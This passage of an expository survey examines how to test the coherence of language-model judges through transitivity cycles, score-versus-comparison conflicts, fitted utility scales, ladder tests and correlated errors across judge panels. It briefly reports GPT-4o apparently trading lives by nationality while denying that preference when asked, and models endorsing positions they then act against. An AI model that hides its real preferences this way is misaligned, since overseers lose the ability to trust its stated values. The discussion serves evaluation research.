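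### When neither is better

Two items may not be equally good even though neither is better. Suppose a judge finds neither of two excellent stories, A and B, better than the other. A's author then fixes a clumsy sentence, producing a slightly better version, A+. If A and B had been exactly equal, A+ would be better than B. But fixing one sentence does not seem enough to make A+ better than B, so A and B were not exactly equal. Chang (2002) uses this small-improvement argument in *The possibility of parity* to show that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every case.

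Chang thinks that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, and she calls such things "on a par". Her argument can be applied to the two stories. Suppose B is clearly better than a third, hopeless story, and a writer improves that story in small steps until it is as good as A. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A and B must be comparable. Another possible view is that nobody can compare the two stories. Davidson and colleagues wondered whether it even makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*.

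Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this chain of steps exploits the vagueness of "comparable", like the argument that removing single grains never destroys a heap. Gustafsson goes further and argues that rational preferences leave no such gaps. Someone who finds neither A+ nor A better than B could swap A+ for B and then B for A, and end up with a worse version of the story they started with. But they need not make the second swap, so this pump is less reliable than the one that exploits Mr S.

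Whether the cause is parity or vagueness, a forced choice can make a sensible judge look erratic. Suppose it always prefers A+ to A, and picks at random when it has to choose between B and either of them. Half the time it will prefer A to B, and half the time it will prefer B to A+. Both will happen in a quarter of cases, and its verdicts will then form a cycle:

A+ beats A, A beats B, B beats A+

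The cycle rate is 25%, the same as for a judge that flips a coin for all three pairs, even though this judge always gets the only clear comparison right. If it always picks the story shown first when it finds neither better, the tester will see position bias instead.

### What a cycle proves

If "better than" is transitive and one item in each pair is really better, a cycle means that at least one verdict is wrong. If the items are equally good or on a par, a cycle of forced choices may contain no error. If Temkin is right that "better than" is not transitive, a cycle might be correct even when the judge was free to answer "neither". And if there are no right answers about taste, none of the verdicts is false, but an editor still has no best story, and the winner depends on the order in which the stories are compared.

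For most questions of taste, then, a tester should suspect the forced choice or a crude rule for combining criteria before concluding that goodness itself runs in circles. Letting the judge answer "neither is better" removes much of the doubt. Two patterns still count as violations if "better than" is transitive:

- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
- A beats B and B beats C, but the judge finds neither A nor C better.

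The check should not penalise a judge that prefers A+ to A but ranks neither of them above or below B. Xu and colleagues' hard measure, which treats near-ties as ties, would count this as a violation. That is right if a verdict of "neither" means "exactly equal", but not if it can also mean "on a par". The tester can tell which is meant by checking whether a small improvement to one item changes the verdict.

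When the prompt does not allow "neither", the tester can repeat each comparison in both orders and count only preferences that appear in more than two thirds of runs. Any ranking fits at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If the judge uses a mixture of rankings, the percentages of runs showing each preference therefore add up to at most 200%, so they cannot all exceed two thirds. Regenwetter and colleagues' test relies on the same limit. With enough repeats, random choices between stories on a par will also rarely pass the cut-off. A cycle that passes it is good evidence that the judge's preferences are cyclic.

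A judge could avoid every violation by always answering "neither". The tester should therefore include some pairs in which one story is plainly worse, such as a published story and a copy with its last page missing.

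## Do the judge's separate value judgments fit together?

A judge can rank every set of stories without a cycle and still contradict itself when asked about the same stories in another way. The table lists four checks of whether a judge's answers to different questions are coherent, each with an example of verdicts that fail it.

| Check | Verdicts that do not fit together |
|---|---|
| "Better" against "worse" | A is the better of two stories, and A is also the worse of the two. |
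| Scores against comparisons | A scores 7 and B scores 5, but B wins when the judge sees both. |
| Principles against cases | Hospitals should ignore patients' wealth, but the richer of two otherwise identical patients should go first. |
| Stronger version against a fixed rival | A new clinic is better than a new road, but the road is better than the same clinic with better doctors. |

### Better and worse

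Liu and colleagues' negation scores measured how often judges pass this check. As with cycles, failing it isn't necessarily a mistake if neither story is better.

The order of the stories affects the result. Suppose a judge always picks the first story. If A comes first in both prompts, the judge names A as both the better and the worse story, so it fails. But if the tester puts B first in the second prompt, the judge names A as better and B as worse, and it passes even though it ignores what the stories say. The tester should therefore ask both questions in both orders.

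### Scores and comparisons

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had judges score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The scores conflicted with the comparisons in 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model.

These figures combine three kinds of conflict. In the first, the answer with the lower score wins the comparison, which is a real contradiction. In the second, both answers get the same score but one of them wins. This need not be a mistake, because one answer can be slightly better than the other even when both deserve a 4. If a judge spread its scores evenly over five grades, two answers picked at random would share a grade 20% of the time, and each of those pairs would count as a conflict if the judge chose a winner. In the third, the scores differ but the comparison is a tie. Wang and colleagues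 recorded a tie whenever the judge changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers, so position bias adds to these conflicts.

To fix the scores, they use a 100-point scale and average the scores the judge might have given, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of giving one answer a 4 and a 40% chance of giving it a 5, while another answer has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would usually score 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. With this method, conflicts fell to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o. Finer scores cannot remove the conflicts that arise when the judge calls a comparison a tie, because two finely graded scores are almost never equal.

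Wang and colleagues also reduced the number of ties. They added up the probabilities the judge gave each verdict in both orders and took the most likely verdict, instead of declaring a tie when the two orders disagreed. For sets of five answers, this cut Llama 3.1 70B's transitivity violations from 15.2% to 4.4%. Its agreement with human-verified verdicts rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. Most of the original violations involved ties, so the judge became much more consistent without getting many more comparisons right.

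### Principles and cases

If a judge says that hospitals should ignore wealth and then puts a richer patient first, it has contradicted itself only if the two patients differ in no other way. If the richer patient is also sicker, the verdict fits the principle. Many principles also have exceptions. Someone who says that lying is wrong may approve of a lie that saves a life, because they never meant the principle to cover such a case. A tester can make this check sound by using pairs of cases that differ only in the feature the principle excludes, and by asking the judge beforehand whether the principle has any exceptions.

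Some evidence suggests that models fail checks of this kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) describes work by Ruoxi Xu and others in which language models often endorsed a position and then acted against it, including on ethical questions.

### Fitting a scale of value to forced choices

The fourth check comes out of a dispute about whether language models have coherent values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that they do, and that their values become more coherent as models grow. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined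 the answers into a probability that the model prefers one event to the other.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the language model values it. This number varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. The probability that it prefers *x* to *y* is therefore

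P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the observed choices. If these numbers also predict comparisons that were left out of the fitting, a single scale of value describes the choices well.

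Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and their cycle rate fell below 1%. They tended to value a gamble at roughly the average utility of its possible outcomes, as the standard theory of rational choice requires.

Predicting a model's new choices is harder than describing its old ones. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fitted scale has only 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. If a model chose at random, no such scale could predict its choices. These points weigh against the objection that a good fit is easy to achieve. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) note in *Incoherent Values?* that philosophers often regard such representations as easy to obtain.

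The low cycle rate is less impressive because the outcomes differed so widely, from pets to the legal status of AI. A model could rank such different outcomes with few cycles and still be erratic about outcomes that are nearly alike.

The fitted utilities also allow a test of principles against cases. To see how GPT-4o valued lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people *N* and fitted a curve for each country:

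U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

They report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. If it says that all lives count equally, it fails the third check.

A large exchange rate can mean that a model gives a lot of weight to nationality, or that it gives little weight to numbers. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. With a difference of 1.15, the rate is about 3 when *a* is 1 and about 10 when *a* is 0.5.

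### Seven versions of the same option

Ajayi and colleagues doubted that coherence on a fixed list of outcomes would extend to new ones. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, and prefers an improved version, A+, to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. Otherwise the three preferences form a cycle.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a "ladder" of seven versions, the original plus three worse and three better. A ladder about a recession, for instance, would run from the most severe to the mildest. Human reviewers found 35 ladders that needed revision. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders, and 100 passed.

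Each model compared all seven steps of each ladder with the same 30 statements from other topics. Each comparison had 20 trials, ten in each order, which made about 420,000 requests per model. For each ladder and rival statement, the result is a curve of seven win rates, so each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve is strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

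A single dip, such as from 50% to 48%, is enough to fail. Because this rule is strict, Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether each curve had a statistically significant upward trend. The table covers the six models they tested both with and without reasoning (writing out a chain of thought before answering).

| Model | Strictly monotonic, no reasoning | Strictly monotonic, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
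|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they nearly always picked the better one. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, yet 58.7% of its curves contained a dip. The dips therefore contradict the model's own direct comparisons, so the tester can count them as failures without assuming that the model ranks the steps correctly.

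Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that reasoning matters more than size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, reached 60.0% without reasoning. Wang and colleagues' results on size are also mixed. Llama 3.1 70B had fewer conflicts between scores and comparisons than the smaller Llama models, but a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters was more consistent than one with 27 billion.

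Other evidence on reasoning mostly points the same way. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, and found that models complied more when they reasoned first. But GLM-4.5 did worse on the ladders when it reasoned. Wang and colleagues also found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 gave conflicting scores and comparisons for 58.8% of pairs, against 29.7% for the ordinary version. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

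### How a coherent judge can fail the strict rule

Random variation alone can produce a dip. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a curve that passes, with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If these were a judge's true probabilities of choosing each step, and the 20 trials were independent, the observed win rates would be out of order about 60% of the time. The judge would then fail the check even though its preferences are perfectly orderly. A judge that finds every step exactly as good as the rival, and so picks at random, would pass about 0.2% of the time.

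This probably overstates the problem for models without reasoning. The experiment ran at a temperature of zero, so 20 trials may provide little more information than one verdict in each order. But repetition does not average out the effects of wording, and each step of a ladder is a different sentence. Suppose a judge prefers all seven steps to the rival, but some accident of wording reverses its verdict on each step with probability *e*. The curve passes only if any defeats come before all the victories, so

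chance of passing = (1 − *e*)⁷ + *e*(1 − *e*)⁶ + *e*²(1 − *e*)⁵ + … + *e*⁷

If *e* is 5%, the judge passes 74% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning. At 10%, it passes 54% of the time. The reversals are still mistakes, but a judge that fails on about a quarter of its curves may be getting only one verdict in twenty wrong, which sounds much more coherent.

Ajayi and colleagues describe a resampling test that would help separate sampling noise from real dips, but their tables do not include its results. They argue instead that noise would affect all topics equally, whereas models without reasoning passed on 68% of curves about life and species and only 38% about personal freedom. This gap does not rule out noise, because noise causes more dips when the rival is about as attractive as the steps. The topics also contain few ladders, with four on life and species, three on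 personal freedom and only one on religion, the other topic on which models did badly.

The rule is too lenient in another way, because a flat curve passes. If a model always chooses the rival, all seven win rates are zero and never fall. Those choices may be correct, since even the best version of a small benefit can be worse than a large one, but they don't show whether the model ranks the steps in the right order. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of strictly monotonic curves, 80.1%, and the lowest share with a significant upward trend, 58.0%. So at least 22.1% of its curves passed without a significant upward trend.

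Flat curves may also explain part of the benefit of reasoning. Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models but reduced the share of upward trends in all six. It may have made the models more decisive, so that more curves stayed at 0% or 100%. A fairer comparison would leave out flat curves and measure the size of the dips in the rest.

### Ladders checked by another model

The check is sound only if each step is better than the one below it. GPT-5.5 tested this in three ways. It chose between every pair of steps in both orders, and a ladder passed if at least 95% of the choices matched the intended order. It sorted all seven shuffled steps and had to get every position right. It also argued, ten times, about whether each step changed only the intended property or introduced something else.

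Of the 146 ladders, nine passed the third test, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ladders because they wanted to remove only those with strong evidence against them. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore lack clear confirmation that every step changes only one thing. If "a mild recession" becomes "a brief recession that spares most jobs", a model may respond to the jobs as well as the severity.

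Using a model as auditor also selects ladders that are easy for models to order. This partly explains the nearly perfect scores on direct comparisons, especially for the GPT-5.4 models, which come from the same company as the auditor. If GPT-5.5 makes the same mistakes as they do about what makes an outcome better, the audit will not reveal them. The selection should, if anything, have made the strict rule easier to pass, so it does not explain the failures. Whether people would agree with a ladder also matters little for internal coherence, as long as the tested model agrees with it. GPT-5.4 with reasoning agreed with the order of every pair of steps on 85 of the 100 ladders, and its failures on those are the most convincing. Nano without reasoning agreed completely on only 24.

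### Preferences that do not motivate

Zhou and Ackerman asked whether fitted utilities predict what a model does when it is not choosing between outcomes. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven models, using outcomes that involved political policies or saving various animals or people of various religions or nationalities. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

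The utilities also rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved. This seems to contradict the ladder results, but numbers are easier to put in order than descriptions, and Ajayi and colleagues deliberately left out ladders that varied only a quantity. Zhou and Ackerman also combined thousands of answers into each scale, which averages out many small errors, while the strict rule is applied to one rival at a time.

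The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and named what a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. In one version the funded item came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing what either one would fund.

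If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better entries when competing for the outcome they preferred. Those entries won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. An offer to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

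Zhou and Ackerman checked that the models could write better and that the panel could recognize the improvement. When the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, the entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. The panel may have rewarded length as well as quality, since it tended to prefer longer entries and this prompt made the essays, grant summaries and incident reports longer. But the entries also improved in other ways. For example, the translations were more fluent. The consequences of winning had some effect too. When winning would fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against those from a competition with no sponsor.

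The result shows only that the fitted utilities did not affect how well these models wrote. The utilities may predict other choices better. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Katarina Slama and others in which preferences predicted a model's advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on how well the model did tasks.

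### Using such a model as a judge

These findings are all compatible if a model's choices roughly follow a scale of value, changes in wording often alter those choices, and the scale is not a set of goals. A rough scale is enough to rank very different outcomes or predict most new choices. It is less reliable for comparing slightly different versions of the same outcome, and the model does not necessarily try harder to achieve outcomes it ranks higher.

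Zhou and Ackerman's result means that a model that ranks outcomes in a disturbing way may not work to bring them about. That is somewhat reassuring in an agent but little comfort in a judge, because people use a judge's rankings directly. If a model favours some nationalities and someone asks it to rank aid projects, the bias will affect the ranking, whether or not the model would act on it. Equally, a judge can rank stories well even if it would do nothing to help the best one win.

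The ladder results matter most when a judge's verdicts are used to train another model. Alibaba's writing model earned its reward by beating a reference story, much as each step of a ladder is compared with a fixed rival. If an improved draft loses to a reference that the earlier draft beat, training rewards the worse draft. A fall in the win rate from 50% to 48% would hardly matter, but a fall from 100% to zero would teach the model to write the worse draft, and the strict rule counts each as one failure. Such dips matter less to someone choosing between widely different plans than to a training program that compares many similar drafts.

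The forced-choice experiments also asked models which outcome they would *prefer*, while a judge usually must say which item is *better* by some standard. A tester should repeat the checks with the judge's own instructions, because changing the prompt can change a model's values without making them much less coherent. When Tak and colleagues told the model Qwen3-4B to respond as if afraid, it refused almost every gamble, however favourable the odds, but its compliance with the axioms of rational choice fell only modestly.

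## What does agreement between several judges add?

A tester can compare a judge with other judges as well as with itself. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on ten items and disagree on six of them. One judge must be wrong on each of those six, so together they make at least six errors. Two judges that were each 80% accurate on the ten items would make only four errors in total, so these two can't both be that accurate. As with a single judge that changes its verdict, the disagreement sets a minimum number of errors but doesn't show which judge made them. One judge might be right every time and the other only four times, or each might be right seven times.

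### An alarm that needs no answer key

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to verdicts with more than two options. The user sets a minimum standard, such as being right more than half the time on each type of item. A computer then checks, for every possible make-up of the answer key, whether all the judges could meet the standard. If no make-up allows this, at least one judge must fall short, and the alarm goes off.

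The paper's example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. One judge was GPT-4 and the other was a panel of the benchmark's human creators. For each pair, each judge could choose answer A, answer B or a tie. Votes by other human experts served as the answer key, which the alarm does not use.

| | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The panel's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
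| Answer key | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4 right | 1 of 4 | 9 of 14 | 4 of 7 |
| Panel right | 2 of 4 | 12 of 14 | 1 of 7 |

(The paper's prose attributes the last two rows to the wrong judges, but its captions and vote counts match the table above.)

GPT-4 chose A only five times, so it would be right only that often if the correct answer were A for all 25 pairs. If the answer key contained eight As, nine Bs and eight ties, the panel could get at most three of the ties right. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that at least one judge fails the 50% standard under every possible answer key, which triggers the alarm.

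This appears to be a mistake. If the panel were right about everything, GPT-4 would be right wherever it agrees with the panel, which by the paper's count is on three of the four As, ten of the 18 Bs and all three ties. Both judges would then pass, so the alarm should not go off.

The alarm does go off if the user requires each judge to be right on at least 70% of the pairs under each label. The panel chose A four times, so the answer key can contain at most five As, because four out of six would be only 67%. By the same reasoning, GPT-4's ten Bs limit the key to 14 Bs, and the panel's three ties limit it to four ties. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 pairs, so both judges cannot meet the requirement under any key.

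According to the experts' votes, both judges fail even the 50% standard. GPT-4 fails it on A, and the panel fails it on ties. The judges disagree on nine pairs, so together they made at least nine errors, but the experts' votes put the total at 21. If the calculation is right, the method raises no false alarms, but it can miss a lot.

One reason is that this version of the alarm uses only each judge's totals. Two judges could have identical totals, each choosing A ten times and calling ten ties, without agreeing on a single pair. Corrada-Emmanuel describes a stronger version that compares the verdicts pair by pair.

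Other limits are harder to remove. The alarm does not show which judge is faulty, and it cannot show that judges who agree are correct. If two judges agree completely, "no possible evaluation can be excluded", according to the follow-up paper *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*. Both might be right every time or wrong every time. If someone proposes an answer key, the method treats it as one more judge, so the key itself may have set off the alarm. Finally, the questions may have no true answers. The alarm then proves only that no answer key would let every judge meet the standard, which need not be any judge's fault.

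### The jury theorem

Agreement can be strong evidence if the judges are reasonably accurate and their mistakes are independent. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it, concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters choose independently and each has the same probability, above 50%, of being right, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

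For example, suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. The majority of three judges is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

With nine judges, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. Adding judges makes the majority less accurate if each judge does worse than chance. If each of nine judges is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time.

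Independence here means that, once we know the correct answer, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. Nine copies of the same judge would agree every time and still be right only 70% of the time. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that competence and independence are in fundamental tension. Such a tension could arise when judges learn from the same good textbooks, which makes them more competent but also leads them to repeat the textbooks' errors.

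### Judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges learn from similar material, and their mistakes are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of it may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two good models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question will be counted as sharing an error.

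Shared errors also affect which models a judge favours. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

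To measure how much a panel loses in this way, researchers borrow a formula from survey statistics. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, the panel contains about as much independent information as

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. The correlation is zero if judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

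The majority verdict of the nine judges was correct on 72.0% of 1,000 items, according to the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% and beat the panel on two other datasets, although finding out which judge is best requires an answer key. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Using models from different companies hardly helped, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

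Newer models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three were between 91% and 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, they were worth 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. On 300 pairs about safety, it was right 68.0% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

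Ignoring shared errors can make a result look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each compare two systems on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that treated each pair as one observation did not. On mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of comparisons.

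A panel equivalent to only two or three independent judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet it outperformed every individual combination. The formula measures how much independent information a panel contains, not how accurate its majority verdict will be. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, its effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models on their own were still more accurate.

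### Giving consistent judges more weight

If some judges are better than others, a panel could give them more weight, but without an answer key nobody knows which they are. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a method called BT-σ, which estimates the weights from the verdicts themselves. It extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge *k* its own number, σₖ, while all the judges share the same item scores, *s*:

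probability that judge *k* prefers *i* to *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/σₖ))

The smaller a judge's σ, the more sharply it responds to differences in score. If σ is large, its verdicts stay close to 50–50. A computer finds the scores and σs that best fit all the verdicts. A judge with half the σ of another has twice the influence on the scores.

Qian and colleagues tried this with eight small open models that compared summaries of news articles. A judge's weight, 1/σ, correlated at 0.90 with how rarely its verdicts formed cycles and at 0.72 with how well its ranking matched human ratings. On a set of chatbot replies, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.67. Eight judges is a small sample, but the weights seem to reflect something about a judge's quality.

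The practical gain from weighting the judges was small. On the summaries, weighting raised the panel's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504. Weighting may still be worthwhile, because a tester without human ratings would not have known to choose Gemma.

The method can also give a good judge too little weight because its verdicts are unusual. Suppose seven equally decisive judges share a ranking, an eighth has nearly the opposite one, and neither ranking contains a cycle. Because BT-σ fits one set of scores to all the judges, the scores will follow the seven, and the eighth will get little or no weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth, their method cannot distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. If most of the judges favour long answers, for instance, the weighted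 ranking may favour them too.

### Agreement depends on the question

Judges agree much more on some questions than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges answered yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o-mini's replies to requests. Some of the requests involved violence, crime or self-harm, and others asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance.

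The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If two judges each call a random 95% of replies safe, they will agree about 90% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table gives alpha for the English replies, with the percentage of matching verdicts in brackets.

| Question about the reply | Violence and crime | Decisions and advice |
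|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Is it safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.52 (77%) | 0.54 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

On violence and crime, agreement was highest on whether the model had refused, which a judge can see in the text, and lowest on cultural sensitivity, which takes more interpretation. The advice results are harder to interpret because almost none of those replies were refusals, and when one answer is so common, a few mismatches can lower alpha sharply.

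Some of the disagreement came from different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges rated most of it safe. The question about cultural sensitivity may have been too vague. The researchers read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations and found that it sometimes checked for any mention of culture and sometimes for stereotypes or discrimination.

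A judge can also give consistent verdicts on a question that divides the panel. On the violence and crime replies, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on cultural sensitivity had an alpha of 0.80 across six languages, even though agreement between the six judges was close to chance. Llama was evidently applying a standard that the other judges didn't share.

### Errors and differences in taste

Judges of fiction may disagree because one is mistaken or because they apply different standards. If one rates spare prose higher and the other rates ornate prose higher, and neither standard is wrong, their opposite verdicts are not errors, so the minimum error count at the start of this section doesn't apply.

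A tester can often find out why two judges disagree. If the disagreement disappears when the judges repeat the comparison or see the stories in the other order, it was probably noise. If one judge marks a story down because it thinks the ending comes from nowhere, but the second page prepares for that ending, the judge has misread the story, whatever its taste. If the judges agree once the tester gives them both the same narrow standard, such as which plot is harder to predict, they may have been answering different questions before.

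Disagreement that survives these checks could still come from a blind spot in one of the judges. A judge that always prefers the longer story is consistent, but few people would call that taste. Deciding which consistent preferences deserve respect is itself a value judgment, and counting the judges who share a preference does not settle it.

When judges have different tastes, a majority vote shows which taste is more common on the panel. If six judges out of nine like spare prose, the panel will usually choose the sparer story, but an editor of a magazine of ornate fiction should listen to the other three. Kohli acknowledges a similar problem with the human annotators, whose majority verdict on ambiguous items may be only the most popular preference, not a correct answer. A judge that agrees with a large minority of people then counts as wrong.

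Agreement between AI judges on taste may also be weak evidence of how readers in general would respond. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. The finding is about writing rather than judging, but models that write alike may well have similar tastes. If so, nine of them could unanimously prefer a story that divides human readers.

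## Does consistency track accuracy where answers are known?

Consistency violations establish only a minimum number of errors. They would be much more informative if judges that contradict themselves less were also more accurate. A tester can check this by measuring judges' consistency and accuracy on questions with known answers and seeing whether the two correlate. If they do, the tester could use consistency checks alone on other questions, assuming the correlation still holds there.

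"Consistency tracks accuracy" can mean several things, and the evidence for each differs. It might mean that the more consistent of two judges is usually more accurate, which would help a developer choose between them. It might mean that a single judge is more often right when its answers agree, which would help a reader decide which verdicts to believe. Or it might mean that making a judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

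### Forecasts with known outcomes

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* was the fullest early test of whether more consistent models are more accurate. The researchers used questions about events whose outcomes became known between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. One set had 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. They tested eight models that newer ones have since surpassed, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

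They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The consistency measure was an arbitrage metric, which treats each forecast as a price at which the forecaster will bet and calculates the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions between forecasts. A bettor who moves a price from *f* to *p* receives ln *p* − ln *f* if the answer is yes, and ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *f*) if it is no. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The bettor guarantees the largest profit by moving the 50% to about 45% and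 the 60% to about 55%, so that they add up to 100%.

- If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.106 on the first bet and wins 0.117 on the second.
- If it does not happen, the bettor wins 0.096 on the first bet and loses 0.086 on the second.

The profit is about 0.01 either way. In general, if the model gives an event probability *p* and its negation probability *q*,

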